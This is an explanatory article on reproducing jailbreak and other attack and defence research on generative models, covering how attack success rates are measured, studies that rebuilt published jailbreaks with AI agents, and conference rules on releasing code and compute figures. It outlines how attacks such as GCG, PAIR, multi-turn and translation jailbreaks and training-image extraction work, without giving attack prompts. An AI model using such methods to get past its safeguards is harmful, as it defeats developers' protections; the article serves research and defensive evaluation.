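# Reproducibility in attack and defence research on generative models: code, datasets and compute

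## What does it mean to reproduce an attack or defence on a generative model?

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images or other media. Some researchers attack these systems to find out what it takes to get output that the developer tried to block, and others build defences. Papers of both kinds often end with a reproducibility statement, a short passage in which the authors set out what they release, what they withhold and what another team would need for a rerun. An invented example, close to many real ones:

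> *Reproducibility statement.* We release our code and our dataset of 200 harmful requests. We evaluated the attack on a popular commercial chatbot and on an open-weight model, and a language model judged the outputs. All experiments ran on one GPU.

From this, a reader can download the code and see whether it starts, and read the 200 requests and decide whether they are harmful. They can probably also try the attack on the open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), if they guess correctly which release the authors used. They can't check the main result, which in such papers is usually the percentage of requests on which the attack worked. The chatbot's name may cover several versions, and nobody outside the team knows which model did the judging, what instructions it had, or how many tries the attack got at each request. "One GPU" (graphics processor) could mean a gaming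 card for an hour or a data-centre card for a month.

### Models, attacks, defences and threat models

A generative model learns from many examples and then produces new material with similar properties. This is roughly the definition in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US standards institute NIST. Text models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise that has been added to pictures step by step. After training, they can start from pure noise and produce a picture that fits a written description. Developers restrict both kinds by training the model to refuse certain requests, giving it standing instructions known as a system prompt, or putting filters around it.

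An attack is a deliberate attempt to make a generative model misbehave. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal, which may be to stop other people using the system, manipulate its output, extract private information, or get past its restrictions and misuse it. Getting past the restrictions through the prompt alone is called jailbreaking. An attacker may also plant bad samples in the training data, hide instructions in a web page that the model will read, or retrain an open-weight model until it stops refusing. Image generators are exposed to much the same attacks, since they also take prompts and learn from scraped data.

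A defence is anything added to make attacks fail or require more effort, such as extra training or a wrapper that inspects or alters the model's input. Reproducing a defence means checking both how often attacks still succeed and how often the defended model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark for jailbreaks, measures both by pairing each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic.

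Neither kind of result means much without a threat model, which describes the assumed attacker. In the NIST taxonomy, this covers the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send requests and read the responses. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal version for jailbreaks, with three parts: a rule for what counts as success, a distribution of possible attacker goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. If a second team changes any of the three, it is measuring something else, even if it runs the same code.

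### One experiment from request to success rate

Most of these experiments start with a set of test requests, each standing for something an attacker might want. These requests are sometimes a poor sample. Chouldechova and colleagues looked through 160 "harmful" requests from an earlier study and found that they included a question about how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work. Between 31% and 52% of the requests, depending on the model, had succeeded without any attack.

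The attack then alters each request, for example by rewording it or adding text, or changes the model's settings. Researchers sometimes develop an attack on one model and use it against another, which is called transfer. The request goes to the target, which includes the system prompt, the length limit and the temperature as well as the model. Temperature controls how random the output is. If it allows some randomness, the model can refuse a request and then answer the same request in full a minute later.

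A judge looks at each output and decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a simple rule that searches for certain phrases, or another language model, and judges make mistakes. The steps are the same for an image generator, except that the judge decides whether a picture shows what the developer meant to block.

The attack success rate, or ASR, summarises all this:

ASR = number of successes ÷ number of trials

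Say a team has 200 test requests. Without the attack, the model gives harmful answers to 10 of them, or 5%. With the attack, it gives harmful answers to 130, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 65%. The team then adds a defence and runs the attack again. This time it succeeds on 30 requests, an ASR of 15%.

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on what counts as a trial. Suppose an attack makes ten tries at each of 200 requests, and 260 of the 2,000 tries work, spread over 130 requests. The ASR is 65% if counted by request and 13% if counted by try. Both figures are correct, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published ASRs generally count goals reached rather than attacks that worked, despite the name.

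They show how much this can matter with a published comparison of two attacks on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open-weight text model. Generation Exploitation scored 89%, while GCG, which uses an automated search to find text to append to a request, scored 31%. But Generation Exploitation had 392 outputs per request to choose from (eight samples under each of 49 settings), while GCG had one. A request with a 1% chance of success on any one try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, since 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but the two scores are not enough to tell.

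Chouldechova and colleagues found that authors frequently define attack success rate (ASR) ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the code they publish. The code therefore often doesn't settle how ASR was measured, and a later reader can seldom work it out unless the authors also kept detailed logs.

### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

"Reproduce" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The usual reference in computing is the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. Its guide for reviewers, *Artifact Review and Badging*, defines an artifact as a digital object that the authors made for the study or that the experiment generated. An attack paper's artifacts include the code, test requests, altered prompts, outputs, judge's verdicts and logs.

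ACM then separates three activities:

- To repeat a result, the original team runs its own experiment again and gets the same answer.
- To reproduce it, a different team gets the same answer with the original authors' artifacts.
- To replicate it, a different team gets the same answer with artifacts that it developed entirely on its own.

ACM used to define "reproducibility" and "replicability" the other way round, so the terms need care in older papers. According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), it swapped them after discussions with a standards body, to match usage in other sciences, and the new meanings apply to badges from mid-May 2020 on. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) defines the terms differently, using "replicable" for work with different data and "robust" for a result that holds when tested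 with new code on the same data.

Real cases don't always fit ACM's definition of reproduction or replication. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreaks, and they describe all 30 as reproduced. The agents rebuilt eight from the text of the original papers alone, which is replication in ACM's terms. For the other 22, the agents could also consult the original authors' code where the paper was unclear, so the new versions were neither the authors' artifacts nor fully independent of them.

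Rerunning the authors' code and writing an independent version catch different errors. If a bug in the authors' code inflates the ASR, a team that reruns the code will get the same inflated figure and call it confirmed, while a team that writes its own version probably won't. But when an independent version fails, it is hard to know whether the original claim was wrong or the second team misread the paper, and the authors' code is the quickest way to find out. ACM conceded in version 1.0 of its badge rules, *Artifact Review and Badging*, that a rerun with the authors' own material is weak confirmation, though an important first step.

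Under the same document's standard, the second result has to fall within a tolerance that is acceptable for that type of experiment, and any difference should not change the paper's main claims. For an ASR, part of that tolerance is statistical uncertainty. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 75 successes on 150 requests. The observed rate is 50%, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%.

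That interval applies to new requests of the same kind, so it doesn't explain every difference in results. A team that reruns the original 150 requests on the same model, with random sampling turned off, should get 75 or very close to it, and 60 would need an explanation. A team that replicates the study with 150 new requests could get a rate ten percentage points higher or lower by chance alone.

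### Why attacks are harder to check than most results

The model that a paper attacked or defended may no longer be available. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) covers 8,931 mentions of language models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of them, the model had a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication, and in 256 cases it was retired before publication. Attack papers may use a different mix of models, so the percentage is only a rough guide. Models can also become unavailable much faster. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes how, in August 2026, researchers went back to a study of their own whose measurements they had finished in June. Ten of the fifteen models they had originally named were no longer available, and they concluded that nobody could now run the study as specified. Their raw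 outputs survive, so others can still check the scoring and arithmetic, but not whether the models would produce those outputs again.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. As *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) explains, the company behind a closed model may update the components around it without telling anyone. This is less of a risk with open-weight models because a team can keep its own copy, although the publisher may still update or remove the public one.

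This problem affects all research on commercial models, but it is worse for attack research because a developer who reads about a working attack has good reason to block it. A failed rerun on the live system is therefore not enough to tell whether the developer has fixed the vulnerability or the attack never worked as well as reported.

Publishing the artifacts needed to reproduce a result can also cause harm. The prompts that would let a colleague confirm an attack may also let a stranger misuse the model, and the saved outputs may contain the material that the developer wanted to block. In most other machine learning research, authors who withhold data do so to protect someone's privacy or a company's property. Chao and colleagues note that researchers have hesitated to publish such prompts because of the potential for misuse, and they list withheld prompts among the causes of irreproducible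 work, along with closed code and commercial systems that keep changing. They published their own prompts because they judged that the benefit to defenders outweighs the risk, though that judgement is disputable and may differ for other attacks.

The compute an experiment needs helps determine whether a second team can rerun it. For an attack, it is also part of the result, because it affects who could carry the attack out and how often. Beyer and colleagues give figures for two well-known jailbreaks. With its default settings, GCG needs 256,000 forward passes (runs of the network) for each request, plus 500 backward passes, which require access to the model's parameters. PAIR, in which a second language model writes and revises the prompts, needs up to 60 answers from the target and 60 from the second model. At 500 tokens an answer, that makes up to 60,000 forward passes, not counting those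 used for judging. A team that matches the published ASR but uses ten times as much compute has reproduced the attack's success rate but not its compute requirement. If a paper reports only "one GPU", without the processor model or the hours used, a second team can't tell whether its own compute use matches.

### Where the statement came from

The reproducibility statement grew out of a wider effort in machine learning that had little to do with attacks. Pineau and colleagues, who ran this effort at NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field, report that researchers kept finding the same gaps in published experiments, which led to a proposal for a checklist in late 2018. The organisers tested it in January 2019 on papers they had already accepted, and from May 2019 they required every author who submitted a paper to fill it in. Authors answered yes, no or not applicable to items that included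 a link to the source code and its dependencies, a link to the dataset, the exact number of evaluation runs, error bars, and a description of the computing infrastructure. The conference expected code with accepted papers that presented a new algorithm, but did not require it. About three-quarters of accepted papers came with code that year, up from fewer than half the year before.

The checklist suited the typical paper of its time, in which researchers trained their own model and measured how well it predicted. It had no item for which version of another company's model was used, or for whether the released material could help an attacker.

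## How often can published attacks be reproduced, and how much does the authors' code help?

There is no single reproduction rate for attacks on generative models. The largest study in which researchers ran the original authors' code covers machine-learning security in general and stops at 2022. A newer study covers language-model safety, but its testers only checked whether the code would run. The most detailed work on jailbreaks used AI agents to write new code instead of running the authors' own. Together these studies suggest that most published results hold up reasonably well once somebody gets the attack working, but that many attempts end before that point.

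### Running what the authors released

*Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) covers papers from the four leading computer security conferences between 2013 and 2022. It includes all 744 papers whose authors trained a machine-learning model and measured its performance. Few of these resemble a jailbreak paper, as typical subjects were malware detection, password guessing and web tracking.

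The team looked for code in each paper, on the authors' websites and through search engines, and found it for 298 papers (40%). They tried to run all 298, allowing one hour for setup and debugging, and at most ten hours for training a model if the authors hadn't supplied a trained one. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. The work took about eight person-years.

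Of the 298 artifacts, 56% did not run. Another 18% ran but lacked the files, settings or output needed to compare the results with the paper's. Of the rest, 4% of the total gave a different result from the paper and 20% gave the reported one. That 20% is about 60 artifacts, or 8% of the 744 papers.

Nearly all of the 92% failed before there was a result to compare with the published one, so the figure doesn't mean that 92% of the papers were wrong. Around 70 artifacts produced a comparable result, and about 84% of those matched. That 84% probably overstates reproducibility in the field, because authors who release working code are likely to be careful about other things too. The time limits have the opposite effect, because some of the models needed months of training and a team that really wanted a result would spend more than an hour on it.

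The most common cause of failure was that authors had not recorded which versions of other people's software their code relied on, and the current versions no longer worked with it. Some repositories lacked data, labels or whole files. One had more than 70 files and no instructions, and another ran successfully but its only output was the word "DONE!". Only 28% worked without extra effort. Artifacts that a conference committee had checked seemed to work more often, though there were too few for a statistical test.

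Olszewski and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Raff, who tried to replicate 255 machine-learning papers by writing new code from their descriptions, without using the authors' code, and succeeded with 62%. The samples are too different for a fair comparison with the 20%, but a clear description may well help more with replication than code that doesn't work.

### Has it improved for language models?

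Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, studied papers on three language-model safety topics from the two years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022: jailbreaks, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads) and hallucination (false statements by the model). They divided the papers into 31 that introduced a benchmark (a standard test for others to use) and 382 that did not. The second group contains the ordinary attack and defence papers, including 246 on jailbreaks.

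The team found an official public repository for 27 of the 31 benchmark papers (87%), but for only 168 of the other 382 (44%). The 44% is close to the 40% for the older security papers, and may be higher than the usual rate because Chu and colleagues took the 382 papers from four well-known reading lists, which probably favour prominent work.

They ran only the benchmark repositories. Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, each tried every repository, with a four-hour limit, on a server with four data-centre GPUs, and the team kept the better outcome. Their headline finding is that only 39% of benchmark repositories run without modification, but the breakdown by topic shows that this is a share of all 31 papers, including those without code. Twenty-four papers had code. The code ran as released for 12 of them, ran after changes for nine, and didn't run at all for three.

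Half is still a poor rate for software meant for other people to use, though it is higher than the 28% in the older study. The testers here had more time and newer code. They also applied a lower standard, counting code as "runnable" if the example scripts ran, without checking whether the output agreed with the paper. The team ran none of the 168 ordinary repositories, so the study doesn't show how often the code for a typical jailbreak works.

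Different repairs to the same code can produce slightly different programs. Chu and colleagues found that 21 of the 27 repositories used OpenAI's Python library, which changed its commands in version 1.0, and that six of these either left the required version unspecified or mixed old and new commands. One tester rewrote the calls by following OpenAI's migration guide. The other wrote wrappers around the old calls or altered the library itself. Both got the code to run. The study doesn't establish whether the differences between their versions affected the results, but two papers that both report using "benchmark X" could also have run different versions of it without any reader knowing.

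Chu and colleagues found no significant correlation between a benchmark's citations per day and several measures of its code quality, including the score from Pylint, a program that looks for errors and poor style in Python code. Citations had a correlation of 0.71 with the most-cited author's h-index, a measure of how many widely cited papers someone has written, though prominent authors did not write measurably better code.

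Papers with working code had more citations, but the evidence for a link is limited. The significant difference was between papers with runnable code and papers with no accessible code, and there were at most seven papers in the second group. The study found no significant difference between papers whose code ran and papers whose code was available but broken. Even if the pattern is real, working code may not be the cause, because well-known research groups may attract more citations and also have more people to maintain a repository.

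### Thirty jailbreaks, rebuilt by agents

The most direct evidence on attacks comes from *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang et al., ICML 2026). One AI agent reads a jailbreak paper and writes a detailed plan, a second writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan line by line and sends it back if anything is missing or different. The agents read the authors' code where it was available but did not run it.

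Fang and colleagues then ran each rebuilt attack in one setting from the original paper, using the same test requests, target model and judge where they could. On average, the rebuilt attacks had an attack success rate (ASR) 0.26 percentage points above the published figure.

That average makes the agreement look closer than it was, because rebuilds that scored too high cancel out those that scored too low. The differences ranged from 16 points below the original to 20 points above. Ignoring direction, the mean difference was 5.7 points by the team's calculation, or 5.9 after correcting three differences in their results table that don't match the success rates printed beside them. Eighteen of the 30 rebuilds scored within five points of the original.

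This is good agreement for experiments on commercial chatbots with some randomness in their output. The agents took an average of 28.2 minutes per attack (range 3 to 96) to write and test the program, excluding the full evaluation afterwards. A second team can therefore start quickly, and withholding code probably delays attackers less than it used to.

Thirty jailbreaks picked at random might reproduce less well. The team considered only papers that used one of two popular sets of test requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, which makes a matching experiment easier to set up. Several of the attacks are variants from the same paper, so there are only 26 separate implementations. Half of the published success rates were above 90%, and at that level a rebuild that works at all has a fair chance of coming close to the published figure.

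If a rebuild's ASR was more than 10 points below the published figure, the system also had a different, longer-running agent look for the problem and patch the code. It ran no such review when a rebuild scored 10 or 20 points too high. The system kept the patched version if its ASR was at least as high as before, even if it now exceeded the published figure. One attack scored well below its reported 95% before this process and 100% after it.

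Six attacks got this extra pass. Fang and colleagues report that it cut the attacks' average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without it, the mean difference for all 30 attacks would be about −1.5 points rather than +0.26. That would still be respectable, but the errors would no longer look balanced around zero.

A matching ASR also doesn't show that an attack produced anything harmful, because the second team may have copied a bad judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that attacks using translation into less common languages scored 96.0% when any output without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model judged how specific and convincing the answers were.

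### What the authors' code added

The results of *Jailbreak Foundry* can be used to estimate how much the code helps in two ways. The simpler one compares the 8 attacks that the agents rebuilt from the paper alone with the 22 for which they also had a repository. On average, calculated from the published table, the rebuilds from the paper alone scored 4.5 points below the reported ASR, and those with a repository scored 2.0 points above it.

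Some of that 6.5-point difference comes from how high the reported ASRs were, not from whether the agents had code. Six of the eight text-only attacks had a reported ASR above 90%, so their rebuilds could exceed it by less than 10 points but fall short by much more. The largest overshoots all came from attacks with a reported ASR between 48% and 76%, and the agents had code for all of them. Among attacks with a reported ASR above 90%, the text-only rebuilds fall short by 5.0 points and the rebuilds with code by 2.0. The one-way repair step probably hides part of the text-only shortfall, since two of the eight attacks went through it, and one of them rose from more than 10 points below its reported ASR to 2 points above.

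Replacing human judges with a model doesn't seem to explain the shortfall. People had judged the original outputs in three of the eight text-only cases, where Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o instead. But the shortfall was slightly larger in the other five cases, averaging 5.5 points.

The team also tested the effect of code directly by having the agents build two versions of five attacks, one from the paper alone and one from the paper and the code. They report a mean attack success rate of 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, a gain of 19.8 points. The gains they list for the individual attacks average 20.8 points, so there is a small error somewhere, but the gain is about 20 points either way.

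The table below shows the five attacks. The text-only figures come from subtracting each reported gain from the with-code result.

| Attack | Published ASR | Paper only | Paper and code | Gain from code (points) | Lines of code in the rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% | 5.2 | 501 |
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 5.3 | 118 |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% | 10.1 | 665 (shared) |
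| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% | 34.8 | 665 (shared) |
| GTA | 100.0% | 51.4% | 100.0% | 48.6 | 1,385 |

EquaCode is nearly a fixed template, so there is little left to get wrong once the agents have the template from the paper. GTA holds a conversation over several turns and adjusts to the target's replies, so its code has to specify what to keep from earlier turns, when to try again and what format each reply must have. Authors often leave such details out of a paper, perhaps because they seem minor. Fang and colleagues found that what the agents took from the repositories was mostly low-level choices of this kind: default settings, longer background text for a role and strict rules for the output format. The agents could usually recover the basic idea of the attack from the paper.

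So the benefit of code plausibly depends on how much of the attack is in the machinery around the prompt, but five cases can't establish this, and GTA alone accounts for almost half of the total gain. A bigger problem is that the team chose the five partly because they included the largest gains in the main results, where rebuilt attacks had beaten the published ASR by a wide margin. Those rebuilds had all used the authors' code, so choosing them guaranteed a high "with code" score, and 20 points is probably too high an estimate for jailbreaks in general.

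A faithful rebuild of an attack that worked 48% of the time should also work about 48% of the time, so a higher ASR doesn't necessarily mean a better reproduction. By that standard, the text-only version was closer to the published result for four of the five attacks, and the code helped only with GTA. The pattern was similar in the full set of 30, where the average absolute gap was 5.2 points without code and 6.2 with it. On this evidence, code made the rebuilt attacks stronger but didn't generally bring them closer to the published results.

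This is partly because the agents improved on the originals. Fang and colleagues attribute SATA-MLM's 20-point overshoot to more reliable retries and a more consistent choice of which word to mask. These changes are sensible, but they make it a somewhat different attack. The cause is less clear for ReNeLLM, which beat its published ASR by 13.5 points. It was one of four rebuilds that the team compared with the original code by hand, and they judged all four faithful, with small deviations such as in default settings. Since the code was so close to the original, the difference may come from the target model, the judge or chance, and better code wouldn't fix any of those.

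A stronger version of an attack can still be more useful for testing a defence. A version of GTA that works half the time would make a defence look much stronger than it is. But checking whether a paper's number was right requires running the authors' own code as they ran it, and *Jailbreak Foundry* doesn't do this for any of its 30 attacks.

The result also depends on which language model plans the rebuild. Fang and colleagues repeated three of the rebuilds with a different model, Kimi-K2.5, as the planning agent. With the same paper and repository, the ASR for GTA fell from 100% to 46%, slightly worse than the version built without any code. The ASR for ReNeLLM fell from 72.4% to 54.0%, while that for PUZZLED, a simple attack, rose slightly. A team that had only the 46% result might well conclude that GTA's published ASR was exaggerated.

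### Image generators and white-box attacks

*Jailbreak Foundry* covers only attacks on text models and excludes white-box methods such as GCG. White-box attacks should in principle be easier to check because they run on open-weight models, but the 30 rebuilds provide no evidence on this.

*PIXJAIL* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a similar team of agents to rebuild 11 attacks that try to get forbidden pictures out of text-to-image models. It had official code for seven of them and rebuilt the other four from scratch. An image attack has more parts to reconstruct, because its ASR can depend on the image sampler, the safety filter and the program that compares the picture with the request, as well as on the prompts.

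Even so, the average error was only 2.1%, and the median was zero. The average was 1.2% for the attacks with code, which implies roughly 3.7% for the four without. This is consistent with code helping, although four attacks is a very small sample. The targets were all open-weight models, either versions of Stable Diffusion or derived from it, so the team could test the same models as the original papers. This may explain much of the difference from the text results.

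The agents also knew the published ASR. When a rebuild's ASR differed from it by more than a set tolerance, in either direction, they revised the rebuild and ran it again, keeping the revision if its ASR was at least as close. This is fairer than correcting only the low scores, but when agents adjust a program until it gives the published number, a match is weaker evidence that the number was right. The process could reproduce a mistake in the original evaluation, because the agents would treat a rebuild that avoided the mistake as a failure and revise it.

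In early 2023, a team including Nicholas Carlini reported that Stable Diffusion could reproduce pictures from its training data almost exactly. They recovered only about 100 images by generating 500 pictures for each of 350,000 prompts, which few people had the computing power to repeat. Webster (2023), working alone, devised a different attack in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* and found a similar number of exact copies. One version of this attack assumes full access to the model. Another needs only four runs of the network per caption, which Webster estimates is about 2,000 times less computation than the original attack. On the first version of Stable Diffusion, however, it relied on the full-access version to narrow down the candidates.

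Webster used a slightly looser definition of a copy and removed false matches by hand, so the two counts aren't exactly comparable. But he used his own method to confirm the main claim, that the model had memorised some of its training pictures. He released the code and prompts, and designed the attack to run on consumer machines so that others could check the result without the original team's budget.

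## What do conferences require authors to release and report?

USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, has become much stricter about releasing artifacts since 2025 and now rejects papers whose authors withhold them without a good reason. Machine-learning conferences mostly ask authors to fill in a form about what they did. Both kinds of conference publish most papers without anyone rerunning the experiments.

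### USENIX Security from 2025 to 2027

Until 2025, USENIX Security authors chose whether to submit their artifacts for checking. That year, the conference introduced an open-science policy that required authors to share artifacts by default, according to its *Artifact Evaluation* page. A committee then checked that the material was available, and the 2025 *Submission instructions* made this check compulsory for every accepted paper. USENIX warned that it would reject papers whose authors shared nothing without a satisfactory reason. But the check came after acceptance, so reviewers could approve a paper without seeing its code.

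USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) required authors to make their artifacts available earlier, when they submitted the paper, through anonymous links so that reviewers could use them. Each paper also needed an "Open Science" appendix of up to one page that listed every artifact necessary to evaluate the contribution and explained how reviewers could get it. The chairs could reject a paper without review if this appendix was missing.

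After conditional acceptance, the artifact committee checked again, comparing the public material with the list in the paper and with what the authors had originally submitted, as USENIX instructed in its call for artifacts. The committee also had to make sure that nothing needed to support the paper's main contributions was missing.

Authors had to deposit a copy of their code in a permanent archive such as Zenodo, which gives each version its own lasting identifier. GitHub, where many researchers keep their code, no longer counted as a place of publication, because a repository's owner can change or delete it at any time. For papers going through only the compulsory check, USENIX Security's *Submission instructions* for 2026 recommended linking to the exact version, so readers would get the code as it stood when the paper appeared.

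Authors who wanted to withhold something had to explain why at submission, and the reviewers decided whether to accept the explanation. If the reviewers rejected it, the authors had to share the artifact or the paper would not be published. The call for papers listed licences, harm to the people studied, and the risk that others would use an attack before defences were in place as possible reasons.

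Authors had to justify each artifact they withheld separately. Those with a proprietary dataset, for example, still had to publish their source code. For sensitive files, USENIX recommended Zenodo's restricted-access option, which stores a file permanently but lets the authors decide who can open it. Authors who restricted access to non-sensitive files would lose their paper's acceptance.

Suppose a team submits a jailbreak paper with attack code, 200 harmful requests and a commercial chatbot's saved answers, but thinks the answers are too dangerous to publish. Under the 2026 rules, the team must say so in the appendix and persuade the reviewers. It must also publish the code and the requests, or justify withholding them.

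The rules now in force, for the 2027 conference, keep most of this. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) gives authors three extra days after the paper deadline to upload their artifacts, which can't be changed after that. It shortens the reason that matters most for attack papers to "adversarial risk". It also asks authors, if at all possible, to show reviewers even the artifacts they won't publish, and only the paper's assigned reviewers get access. The jailbreak team's reviewers could then check whether the chatbot's unpublished answers are as harmful as the paper claims.

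The 2026 call for papers invited work that replicated earlier results or investigated why a replication had failed. The 2027 call excludes replication submissions without explanation. This makes checking someone else's attack less attractive, because researchers have one fewer place to publish such work.

### The other security conferences

The paper template for ACM CCS 2026, another leading security conference, requires a similar appendix. Authors must list their artifacts, explain how reviewers can get them, and justify anything they can't share. Possible reasons include "deployment risks if adversarial methods are released prematurely". If authors can't share everything, CCS encourages them to provide partial, synthetic or redacted artifacts so that reviewers can still assess the method. For example, the jailbreak team could supply its real scoring code with harmless stand-ins for the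 chatbot's answers. Reviewers could then confirm that the scoring works, but they couldn't check whether the original answers were scored correctly.

Artifact evaluation is voluntary at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Its *Artifact Evaluation Process* for 2026 invites authors to submit artifacts after their paper has been accepted and lets them choose which badges to apply for. They can include private data or code and tell the committee that they won't publish it, but the committee may refuse the badges if the public part means little without the rest. NDSS, the fourth of the leading security conferences, also ran a voluntary evaluation in 2025, and the IEEE organisers drew on its instructions when writing their own.

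### What the badges certify

A paper can earn up to three badges at USENIX Security, and they certify quite different things. USENIX Security's *Badges* page defines them as follows:

- *Artifacts Available* means that the artifacts described in the paper are in a permanent public archive. The badge requires nothing about documentation, correctness or whether the code works.
- *Artifacts Functional* means that the committee found the artifacts documented and complete, and could run them.
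- *Results Reproduced* means that the committee used the artifacts to get the paper's main results, within a tolerance that still supports the main claims.

Only the first is compulsory. The repository without instructions that Olszewski and colleagues found could earn it today if the same files were uploaded to Zenodo.

For the other two, authors write a guide, usually no more than three pages long, that lists the paper's major claims and explains how to reproduce each one. Committee members then discuss the artifact with the authors for about four weeks and help them fix problems. A reproduced badge therefore applies to the repaired artifact, which may be quite different from the one first submitted. Later users benefit from getting working code, but the badge is weak evidence that a stranger could have reproduced the results from the original files without help.

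A running tally, *USENIX Security*, gives the number of badges each year:

| Year | Artifacts evaluated | Functional | Reproduced | Reproduced as share of evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 114 | 98 | 65 | 57% |
| 2023 | 140 | 119 | 96 | 69% |
| 2024 | 142 | 126 | 99 | 70% |
| 2025 | 394 | 204 | 150 | 38% |

The apparent collapse in reproducibility in 2025 mainly reflects a change in who took part. In 2024 all 142 artifacts came from volunteers, who presumably expected to do well. In 2025 the total includes every accepted paper that went through the compulsory availability check, and many of those authors probably never applied for another badge. The tally doesn't separate them from authors who applied and failed, so there is no way to work out a failure rate.

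The number of reproduced badges rose by half, from 99 in 2024 to 150 in 2025. It is fairer to compare them with functional badges, since authors had to request those in both years. There were 79 reproduced badges for every 100 functional ones in 2024 and 74 in 2025. This small decline could easily come from a larger and less selective group of applicants.

The 70% for 2024 is much higher than the 20% that Olszewski and colleagues achieved with code from earlier security papers, many of whose authors had never prepared their code for others to use. The badge counts cover all kinds of security research, so the 70% isn't specific to attacks on generative models.

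### Checklists at the machine-learning conferences

Many attack papers go to machine-learning conferences instead, where the main tool is still the checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2019. By 2025 it also included a question on whether authors had described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The item on computing resources covers whether the paper gives enough information about processor type, memory and running time to reproduce each experiment. Under the accompanying guidelines, authors should also report the compute used by each run and the estimated total, and disclose whether the whole project needed more compute than the reported experiments, for example because other experiments failed.

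Three papers from 2026 show how differently authors answer this item. All three answered "yes":

- *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) names the processor, an NVIDIA L40S, and gives a total of 120 GPU-hours for one part of the work, fitting small diagnostic models called probes.
- *Quantitative Assessment of Crystal Structure Prediction* (2026) names its processors, says that each run used between one and seven of them, and points to the training times in an appendix. It also states that the authors don't report the compute used in preliminary development, which the guidelines ask them to disclose.
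- *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026), which describes an attack on the vision systems of self-driving cars, only refers the reader to another section of the paper.

None of these papers is about a generative model, and three examples can't show what is typical. But they show that a "yes" can cover anything from a usable figure to a cross-reference. Authors assess their own papers, and the question is whether the information is in the paper, so they can truthfully answer "yes" even if their code doesn't run.

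The other large conferences ask for less or leave more to the authors. As of 2025, ICLR strongly encouraged but did not require a reproducibility statement of about a paragraph, which didn't count towards the page limit. ICML, in its paper template for that year, encouraged authors of accepted papers to publish their software and data where appropriate. The ACL conferences, which cover language technology, required authors to complete a responsible-research checklist, including whether they had reported the size of their models, their total computing budget and the hardware they used.

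These requests don't seem to have made reporting routine. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers 13,921 papers from leading language-technology conferences. Only 49.6% named a GPU model that the study could identify, and 38.5% gave both the model and the number of GPUs. Some of the others may not have used their own GPUs, for instance if they only sent requests to a commercial model, so these figures probably overstate how many authors left out relevant information. But the 38.5% includes papers that don't report how long the GPUs ran.

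*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) concluded that authors report their compute too rarely, even though some conferences require a statement about it. When a paper named the GPU model but not how many were used, the study assumed one as a safe minimum, so the real number may have been higher.

### The CVPR compute form

CVPR, the largest computer vision conference, tried a more detailed form in 2026 and required it with every submission. The conference covers image generators, so papers on attacks against them can appear there. It received 16,092 submissions and accepted 4,089 (CVPR, 2026).

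The form has five sections, and CVPR made only two of them compulsory:

1. Hardware used (compulsory).
2. Compute needed to reproduce the main result (optional).
3. Compute used by the whole project, including failed attempts (optional).
4. Anonymised logs of the experiments (optional).
5. Verification and comments (compulsory).

The two compulsory sections take about five minutes. Authors who complete the first three sections and the last can win awards for efficiency, and those who also submit logs can win one for transparency. Even in the compulsory sections, authors can opt out of reporting their compute. In a clarification, the CVPR organisers told those who couldn't or didn't want to report it to submit the form with an explanation, and they accepted competitive considerations as a reason.

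Splitting the compute between sections 2 and 3 is a good idea. Section 2 covers what a second team would need for a rerun, and section 3 covers what it took to find the result. Suppose an attack takes 5 GPU-hours to run, but developing it took another 400 GPU-hours on versions that didn't work. A reader who only wants to check the paper needs the first figure, while one who wants to know how hard it would be to discover a similar attack needs both. Most papers that report compute give one number without specifying which it is.

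The form also fits attacks less well because Section 2 is for reporting the compute needed to train and evaluate the final model and strongest baseline, and many attacks involve no model training. CVPR advised authors whose work didn't fit to choose "other" and explain.

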